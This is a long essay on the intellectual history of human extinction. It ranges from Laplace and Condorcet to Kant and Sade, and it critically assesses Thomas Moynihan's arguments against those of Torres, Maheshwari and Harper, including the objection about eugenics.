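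In 1796, Laplace wrote that a comet collision was so improbable within a century that nobody needed to fear it, but that small chances add up to a very great one over many centuries. Olbers's later estimate implies a chance of about 0.5% over a million years and 99% over a billion. The danger therefore matters to a species hoping to last a billion years, even though one person can reasonably ignore it.

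Laplace used the collision mainly to explain the past, and did not draw that conclusion about the future. He suggested that a collision might account for the recent date of civilisation. Moynihan writes that Laplace remained confident that civilisation "would re-emerge and be replayed". In Laplace's account, though, a few people survive the disaster, forget the arts and sciences, and have to begin again, like Plato's herdsmen on the mountains. He could therefore expect civilisation to recover without believing that an extinct humanity would return.

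### D'Holbach and Condorcet

Anyone who shared the period's casual attitude to the loss of planets and believed that humans lived elsewhere would not have been troubled by a comet destroying the Earth. The Conversation quotes a British astronomer who wrote in 1750 that the loss of a planet might matter as little in the universe as "Birth-Days or Mortalities" do on Earth. Denis Diderot instead expected humans to return. When asked at a dinner in the 1760s whether they would die out, he said yes, but added that the two-legged animal called man would appear again after some millions of years.

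Baron d'Holbach, a friend of Diderot's and an outspoken atheist, mocked the idea that beings like us inhabit other planets. In his *System of Nature* (1770) he described humanity as a product peculiar to this globe in its present position, and said the species would have to change or disappear if that position changed. On this view, people could not be nonchalant about human extinction on the grounds that humans also lived elsewhere. But humans might still reappear on Earth, because d'Holbach also believed in spontaneous generation. He asked whether producing a man without parents would be any more marvellous than producing an insect from flour and water. His case that the loss of humanity would be permanent is therefore strong if the Earth itself is destroyed, but weaker if the planet survives.

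The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and revolutionary politician, included the same physical condition in a forecast of progress. He wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* while hiding from arrest in 1793 and 1794, and it was published in 1795, after his death. It divides the past into nine stages and adds a tenth for the future. Condorcet reasoned that since scientists can predict natural events from known laws, knowledge of the past should also support a probable forecast of human affairs.

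Condorcet argued that progress has no fixed limit because knowledge speeds the growth of further knowledge. As facts multiply, people find general rules that cover many of them at once, so students quickly learn what took the discoverers years. A young man leaving school, he remarked, already knew more mathematics than Newton. Better instruments then bring new facts within reach, and wider schooling supplies more people to study them. He concluded that human improvement has "no other limit than the duration of the globe" and can never go backwards, provided that the Earth keeps its place in the system of the universe and the laws of that system cause neither a general upheaval nor changes that would deprive humans of their present faculties and resources.

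Moynihan traces the first notions of humanity's long-term potential to the 1790s, and to Condorcet in particular. The idea of a long future was older. In 1737 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre, best known for a plan for perpetual peace in Europe, had written that human reason was still in its infancy and had an immense stretch of improvement ahead. He thought wars, superstition and jealous rulers could only delay progress. Condorcet added reasons why progress should accelerate, and he named physical events that could stop it for good.

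It is unclear whether one conditional clause amounts to concern about extinction. Its scope supports that reading, because it includes more than the death of everyone. Humans who survived without their present faculties or resources would also have lost the future Condorcet describes, so the clause covers both halves of the modern definition of existential risk. Condorcet also knew the science, having written a prize essay on the theory of comets.

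But Condorcet, an expert on probability, did not estimate how likely such an upheaval was, call it a tragedy or ask how anyone might prevent it. He did answer another distant problem, that population might outgrow the food supply. He argued that future techniques would produce more from less land, and that people would understand that they owe the unborn happiness rather than mere existence. By comparison, the clause about the Earth looks like a careful scientist's proviso. Condorcet recognised that the human future could be cut short, but I can find no sign that this worried him.

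### The last man

Novelists and poets described the early end to humanity that Condorcet had mentioned only in a subordinate clause. Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville's *The Last Man* appeared in 1805, shortly after its author's suicide. It takes up Montesquieu's theme of depopulation, with the soil exhausted, births almost ceased, and only one couple still able to have children. But God sends Adam to persuade the man to give her up, so that the world can end and the dead can rise. The physical causes are modern, but the story is an apocalypse in Moynihan's sense and fails all three of his tests.

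The eruption of Mount Tambora in Indonesia in 1815 dimmed the sun and ruined harvests around the world. In 1816, according to The Conversation, one newspaper listed ways humanity might perish, from global cooling to rising seas, and concluded, "Here, then, is a very rational end of the world!" The newspaper added that the probability of such a disaster was "daily increasing". That may be true of steady cooling, but not of a random collision.

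Lord Byron wrote "Darkness" that summer in Switzerland. In the poem, the sun goes out, people burn their houses for light, and the last two survivors die of horror at the sight of each other. Nobody returns and no god explains the event, so the poem passes two of the tests. It is ambiguous on the third because the Earth still swings through space, but everything on it is dead, the stars have lost their light, and in the last line darkness itself "was the Universe". Samuel Taylor Coleridge had come closer to describing an indifferent nature in a private notebook in 1811, where he pictured the Earth scorched by a comet "and still rolling on", its cities empty.

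Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826) is about that indifference. Its narrator, Lionel Verney, outlives the plague and ends up alone in Rome, while the seasons go on as before. Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that this is the first novel about human extinction in the modern sense, one of the few "firsts" he is willing to name. It meets the tests of an enduring universe and a meaningless end more clearly than any earlier work discussed here.

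*The Last Man*, Moynihan's best example, is weakest on whether extinction is permanent. Near the end, Verney asks whether the world will not "be re-peopled" by the children of some pair of lovers who survived out of his sight, and he sails off to look for other people. He hopes for survivors, not a cosmic cycle, so Shelley is not relying on plenitude. But if Moynihan applied his test to her as strictly as he does to Lucretius, the novel would pass only because Verney asks whether humanity will be renewed, whereas Lucretius promises renewal.

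### The dispute over dates

In FUTURES Podcast's *Humanity’s Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*, Moynihan says that people began to worry about extinction from natural causes around 1750, and about causing it themselves around 1900. The philosopher Émile Torres, whose book *Human Extinction* covers the same history, puts the change later. In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, Torres (2026) distinguishes three kinds of extinction. In demographic extinction the species disappears, perhaps only for a time. In terminal extinction it disappears forever, and in final extinction it also leaves no worthy successors. In Torres's account, Xenophanes accepted demographic extinction, Christianity then made even that unthinkable, and the belief that humanity was indestructible faded only in the nineteenth century, as Christianity declined.

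In Salon's *We’re all gonna die!* (2023), Torres explains how people came to take human extinction seriously. Secularisation made permanent extinction conceivable, and in the 1850s physicists identified the first credible threat when they realised that the second law of thermodynamics implied the sun would burn out and the universe would run down. Torres dismisses earlier scenarios, including comets, as "hardly more than hand-waving" that few people took seriously.

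That is unfair to Lalande and Olbers, whose reasoning about collisions was sound, and to Buffon, whose cooling Earth already had an expiry date. D'Holbach is also difficult to fit into a chronology in which permanent extinction first appears in the nineteenth century. So is the Parisian diarist of the 1780s, quoted in The Conversation, who imagined the Earth drifting away from the sun with the human race annihilated and its surface "barren, depopulated". On the question of who had the idea first, Moynihan's earlier date stands. (His popular articles do need checking on dates. This one has Galileo writing in the 1660s and Halley in 1753, years after each had died.)

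Torres has the better case about what people generally believed. The writings of a few philosophers and diarists do not show that educated Europeans had stopped thinking of humanity as indestructible. The panic of 1773 does not show it either, since frightened Parisians may have expected the Last Judgement. But Torres's evidence also comes mostly from scientists and men of letters, and Salon dates the spread of secularisation from the educated classes to the general public to the 1960s, so neither historian has direct evidence that most people's beliefs changed before the twentieth century.

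They also disagree about what kept people from accepting permanent extinction. If it was Christianity, unbelievers should have been the first to accept it. D'Holbach did, but Diderot, who was no more devout, still expected humans to come back. That favours Moynihan's view that losing one's religion was not enough. But the second law of thermodynamics, unlike atheism or Cuvier's fossils, set a limit on the whole universe. It therefore threatened the other planets as well, and with them the endless time that any recurrence requires.

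Even then, some physicists resisted. In 1876 Josef Loschmidt wrote that he hoped to dispel "the terroristic nimbus of the second law" (quoted by Torres), which made the law seem to destroy all life in the universe. In 1890 the mathematician Henri Poincaré proved that a closed mechanical system confined to a limited space will almost always return, given enough time, arbitrarily close to its starting state. Leibniz had supposed much the same about human history.

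## Kant and humanity's responsibility for its own survival

Physics could cast doubt on the endless time that recurrence requires, but it could not settle whether the end of humanity would matter. Moynihan argues that people first had to accept the fact-value distinction, which separates claims about how the world is from those about how it ought to be. As long as they believed that nature preserved whatever was good, they had no reason to preserve it themselves. In his 2019 thesis, he credits Immanuel Kant, among others, with the insight that values depend on human stewardship.

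### Hume and the argument from design

David Hume had made the logical point in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he noticed that moral writers slide from sentences about what "is" to what "ought" to be, and asked them to justify the step. His *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779 after his death, deal with people who see moral purposes in nature and argue that the order of the world must have a wise and good designer, as a house has an architect. Philo, the sceptic, replies that the universe is not much like a house and that a flawed world is poor evidence of a perfect maker. He concludes from the mixture of pleasure and pain in life that the source of all things "has no more regard to good above ill, than to heat above cold".

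If Philo is right, no one can infer that humanity will survive from how terrible its loss would be. But Philo also tries out the old Epicurean idea that, in endless time, a finite number of particles must return to every arrangement, including the present world. This works like Leibniz's argument about possible books. The fact-value distinction removes the moral argument for plenitude but not this argument from counting arrangements, so a person can reject any moral order in nature and still expect humans to return. Moynihan conceded as much to 80,000 Hours when he said that pagan writers could believe species were indestructible without making any claims about their value.

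### Rules that guide inquiry

The moral support took the form of an argument about waste:

1. A universe almost empty of minds would be a waste.
2. Nature wastes nothing.
3. So there are minds throughout the universe.

Leibniz wrote that there is nothing "fallow, sterile, or dead in the universe". This idea still troubled the political thinker William Godwin after Olbers proposed in 1802 that the asteroids were the ruins of a shattered planet. According to The Conversation, Godwin noted that the creator must then have let part of his creation become "unoccupied".

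Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) gives a reason to reject the second step. Kant distinguishes concepts that describe objects from regulative ideas, which guide inquiry without describing anything. In one of his examples, from medicine, physiologists assume that every part of an animal has a use. The assumption helps them because it leads them to investigate organs they don't understand, but if they find no use for an organ, they can't cite the assumption as proof that it has one. "Nature wastes nothing" is a rule of the same kind. An astronomer may follow it by searching a planet for inhabitants, but can't use it to predict what the search will find.

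In *Cosmic Fichteanism vs Cosmic Sadism*, Moynihan also treats the uniformity of nature as a standard that inquirers set themselves rather than something they have discovered. On this view, Lyell was entitled to look for familiar causes in the Earth's past, but not to conclude that unfamiliar ones had never operated.

Moynihan then argues that all knowledge of facts depends on values, although no value is itself a fact. His reason is that people correct a false description only because they accept that their descriptions ought to be true. His argument is plausible for the norms of inquiry, but it doesn't establish any moral norms. Someone can accept that she ought not to contradict herself without accepting that she ought to keep her promises, and Kant gave morality a separate foundation.

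Kant's point removes a bad argument for a populated universe, but it doesn't show that the universe is empty. In the same *Critique*, he writes that if experience could settle the matter, he would bet everything he had that at least one of the visible planets has inhabitants. He called this a strong belief, not knowledge. By 1830 the philosopher F.W.J. Schelling had dropped the belief itself, and thought it naive to presume that humanlike beings exist everywhere.

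### Kant's change of mind

The young Kant had been as unconcerned about the end of worlds as anyone in Moynihan's history. His *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755) describes a universe in which order spreads outwards from a centre while the oldest worlds decay. Planets eventually lose speed and fall into their sun, whose fire scatters them as dust, and the dust gathers into new planets. Kant called this cycle the "phoenix of nature". According to Schonfeld's *The Phoenix of Nature*, the image occurs only once in Kant's book but can be understood as its unifying idea.

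Kant told his readers not to lament the destruction of a world "as a real loss for nature". He made no exception for humanity, because "producing humanity cost nature nothing", and he recommended viewing such collapses with a kind of pleasure. He was calm about this because he expected new worlds to replace the old ones and immortal souls to outlive them all. Even then, he only half accepted the argument about waste, since he thought most planets had inhabitants or would have them one day but allowed that some might be empty, just as the Earth has deserts.

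Kant had earlier asked whether nature would permit an empty universe. By 1790, in the *Critique of the Power of Judgement*, he was asking only what such a universe would be worth, and he wrote that without human beings the whole of creation would be a mere desert, existing in vain. This view is closer to Moynihan's position than anything in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781).

The best-known passage comes from Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), which opens with a joke about a Dutch innkeeper who painted a graveyard on his sign above the words "To Perpetual Peace". Moynihan writes in The Conversation that Kant "pessimistically proclaimed" that global peace may come only in the graveyard of the human race. In context, the line is a warning in an argument for banning assassins, poisoners and broken surrender terms. Kant argues that such methods destroy the trust enemies need to make peace,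 and so lead to a war of extermination. No court stands above states, so neither side can claim to be punishing the other. A war that wiped out both sides, and all right along with them, would bring peace only "over the great graveyard of humanity", so states must never fight one. In The Conversation, Moynihan names the Russian writer Vladimir Odoevskii, writing in the 1830s and 1840s, as the first to propose that humanity might destroy itself with its own technology. Kant had imagined war destroying humanity decades earlier, though he named no weapon that could do it.

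Later in the same essay, Kant seems to go back to trusting nature, saying that "the great artist nature" guarantees perpetual peace. War drives peoples into states for protection, selfish citizens hold one another in check under common laws, and trade makes war too expensive. Even a "nation of devils" could set up a working state if its members were intelligent. If nature guarantees peace, people hardly need to take responsibility for their future.

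But Kant limits the guarantee. He says that people do not observe a purpose in nature but only add it in thought, which makes it a regulative idea. He also says that the guarantee is "not sufficient to foretell the future of this peace", only enough to make working for peace a reasonable duty. With those limits, the passage is compatible with Moynihan's reading, but it shows that Kant's sense of duty depended on some hope that nature would support human efforts, whereas Moynihan starts from a view of nature without that hope. *Kant on the History and Development of Practical Reason*, a recent study, describes Kant's history of reason as a "teleological vision", a side of Kant that Moynihan plays down.

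In *The Contest of Faculties* (1798), Kant said that the French Revolution proved humanity's moral tendency, in particular through the sympathy it aroused in onlookers who had nothing to gain. He expected progress to continue for an immeasurable time, on a condition much like Condorcet's, that no second upheaval of nature pushed humans aside to make room for other creatures. An earlier upheaval, for which he cited the naturalists Petrus Camper and Johann Friedrich Blumenbach, had buried animals and plants before humans existed. Kant wrote that a human being is a trifle compared with the power of nature, but that it is a serious matter when rulers treat people as trifles, by using them as tools or having them slaughtered in wars. He accepts both that nature doesn't protect humanity and that people still have duties to one another.

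Moynihan also says that Kant soon worried about "a descendent offshoot of humanity" that would be more intelligent and push humans aside. The 1798 passage mentions only other creatures, not descendants. Lovejoy, who named the principle of plenitude, argued in *Kant and Evolution II* that Kant's definition of species ruled out one changing into another. The nearest match I know of is a footnote in Kant's *Anthropology*, also from 1798, where he wonders whether an orangutan or chimpanzee might acquire a human form and the organs of speech after some future upheaval. Such a creature would succeed humanity but not descend from it. It also looks rather like the return of the human form that Moynihan associates with plenitude.

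### Sade's welcome of extinction

The Marquis de Sade, writing in the same years, agreed that nature is indifferent to humanity but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Philosophy in the Boudoir* (1795), he imagined the human species extinct and the stars moving no more slowly for it. One character tells another that, under his system, exterminating the human race would be a "service" to nature, and the other agrees. In *Juliette*, a few years later, Sade wrote that nothing would be more desirable than humanity's total extinction. Moynihan considers this the earliest statement of its kind. Augustine had welcomed the idea of everyone giving up sex, but only because it would bring the City of God sooner, so he was welcoming an apocalypse in Moynihan's sense.

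Moynihan replies first that Sade has not really separated facts from values. Sade argues that destruction cannot be a crime because it is a law of nature, which is the step from "is" to "ought" that Hume questioned. Moynihan also replies that Sade never grasped extinction as final, because he expected nature to fill the gap with "new constructions". This second reply is weaker. Moynihan takes the new constructions to be returning humanoids, but the phrase need not mean that, and Cuvier too expected other beings to replace the living ones.

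The first reply succeeds, but if nature's indifference gives no reason to destroy humanity, it also gives no reason to protect humanity. Moynihan accepts this, and writes that the discovery that nature contains no justice "licenses no practical action". The duty to prevent extinction must therefore come from somewhere else.

### The argument for responsibility

Moynihan bases the duty on the people who hold values. He sets out his reasoning in several places, and it comes to this:

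1. Values bind only through agents who adopt them.
2. Such agents can vanish for good.
3. So whoever acts on any value has reason to protect the existence of agents.

In the Anti-Apocalyptus newsletter, he calls this duty "the imperative behind all imperatives".

The first premise is less Kantian than it looks. On the *Journal of the History of Ideas* blog, Moynihan describes norms as "things that we elect to bind ourselves by". Kant thought that the moral law comes from each person's own reason, but also that it binds everyone unconditionally. If people merely elect their values, they can elect not to care whether humanity survives. The premise also fits some values better than others. If all moral agents vanished but other animals remained, an injured animal's pain would arguably still be bad, although nobody would have a duty to relieve it.

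The second premise is about the physical world, and the evidence for it comes from geology, biology and astronomy. Kant's bet that other planets are inhabited might seem to weaken it. Moynihan can reply that the existence of other minds is only probable, and that it would be rash to risk the only known minds on that belief.

Even if both premises are true, the argument gives a reason to prevent extinction only to people whose values require a future, not to everyone who holds "any value". A scientist who hopes that later generations will finish her work has such a reason, but someone whose only aim is that nobody should suffer does not, because a universe with nobody in it would meet that aim. Similarly, a duty to keep promises requires people to keep the ones they make, but not to ensure that there will always be people making promises.

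Kant himself put justice before survival. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* he defended the Latin proverb "let justice be done even if the world should perish", although he softened it in translation so that only the world's rogues perish. He said political principles must rest on right "whatever the physical consequences may be". Two years later, in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he wrote that if justice perishes, there is no longer any value in human beings living on the Earth.

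A better Kantian argument starts from peace. Kant thought that people have a duty to work towards perpetual peace, which they can approach only over many generations. He also thought that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Anyone who accepts the duty to work towards peace therefore has a reason not to destroy the people who would carry on the work. The argument clearly rules out a war of extermination. It also gives people some reason to deflect a comet, but Kant never says how much effort they owe to preventing a natural disaster.

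Another of Moynihan's arguments relies less on Kant. People have often been wrong about what matters, and they may still be wrong. Later generations can discover any mistake if humanity survives, but extinction would make it permanent. Even someone unsure of her values therefore has a reason to help humanity survive, provided that later generations will be free to act on what they learn and will not do more harm than good in the meantime.

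The philosopher Kritika Maheshwari, who reviewed *X-Risk* sympathetically, asks whether Moynihan has justified concern about extinction or only explained it. His history may show how people who reason about their duties came to worry about the end of reasoning, but it doesn't follow that they are right to worry, or that the worry should outweigh everything else. Moynihan tries to supply the justification by calling those who welcome extinction "genealogically illegitimate", because, he argues, people could form the idea of extinction only by taking responsibility for themselves. But where an idea came from doesn't settle how people may use it.

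Maheshwari also asks whom the duty protects. Kant's ethics requires respect for persons, and people who will never exist have no autonomy to respect. Kant did believe in duties to posterity, but a duty to improve future people's lives does not imply a duty to ensure that they exist. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, can count the lost happiness of those who would have lived. Moynihan sometimes writes this way too, as when he says that giving up the fight to maximise value is immoral. He would need a further argument to combine this view with Kant's ethics.

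In another case, she supposes that humanity could survive only by wiping out all non-rational life. Many people would find this abhorrent, though it might seem acceptable if only rational beings have unconditional value. She also asks what Kant's duties to oneself would imply if some people had to sacrifice themselves to save the rest.

Maheshwari asks whether humanity's potential would survive if a "superrational" artificial intelligence replaced human life. Moynihan's argument implies that it might, since his premises are about agents, not humans specifically, and he says that the task does not belong to one species. The AI would have to be an agent that really holds values, not just a very capable machine. If it did hold values, the human species could end permanently without the loss that his argument is meant to prevent. Torres's category of final extinction, in which humanity leaves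 no worthy successors, describes that loss better than Moynihan's definition does.

### Coming of age and eugenics

Moynihan describes this growing sense of responsibility as humanity's "coming of age". The image goes back to Kant's *What is Enlightenment?* (1784), in which people throw off "the yoke of immaturity" and begin to think for themselves. The guardians in Kant's essay are human authorities who do other people's thinking for them, but Moynihan replaces them with nature or providence, and the individual with the species. His version is easy to understand but slightly at odds with his view that nothing guarantees progress, because children normally grow up whether or not they try to.

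Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, objects to this story of maturity. He complains that *X-Risk* presents the discovery of extinction as a triumph of Enlightenment reason and never uses the word "eugenics". Many of those who first took responsibility for the survival of the species wanted to control who had children. The physician Caleb Saleeby declared in 1909 that "eugenics is going to save the world", and the biologist Julian Huxley warned in the 1930s that without it humanity would gradually destroy itself. Harper says Moynihan describes J.B.S. Haldane's eugenics only as the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution". He also points out that *X-Risk* recommends "bioenhancement" as the way to the future.

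Harper's history counts against treating concern for the species as a sign of moral maturity, since people with that concern also called for the "degenerate" to die out. It does not show that the risk of extinction is unreal. Harper does not accuse present-day researchers of malice, and he calls their aims laudable.

Moynihan had made two concessions before Harper's review appeared. In the Anti-Apocalyptus newsletter, he said that Enlightenment thinkers often extended their universal ideals only to certain groups, with "tragic and criminal consequences", but that the ideals remained sound. He later told 80,000 Hours that the book had given humanity too much unique significance, and he now counted animals among those for whom the world should become better. These concessions deal with hypocrisy and human exceptionalism, but not with eugenics.

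In a 2023 Noema essay, Moynihan argues that people long assumed extinct animals had deserved to die out, and that this assumption "dovetailed with racism and eugenics". Victorian writers described the killing of Indigenous peoples as the working of a natural law, which hid that governments and settlers had chosen to do it. As late as 1930, one author compared "unlovely" human beings to the dinosaurs and called them "necessary waste". Moynihan replies that extinction often results from bad luck, as it did when an asteroid struck, and that people are to blame for the extinctions they cause because they could have acted otherwise.

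This answers the charge that he avoids the subject, but it answers only part of Harper's argument. The essay groups eugenics with indifference to extinction, the attitude that the weak may as well disappear. But Harper's eugenicists feared the extinction of humanity or the collapse of civilisation, and wanted to prevent it by controlling reproduction.

Kant objected even to princes hiring out their soldiers, because it used people as "mere machines and tools". On that principle, nobody may sterilise or kill people for the good of the species, however serious the danger. But this limit holds only if people's rights come before the survival of humanity, and Moynihan's "imperative behind all imperatives" puts survival first.
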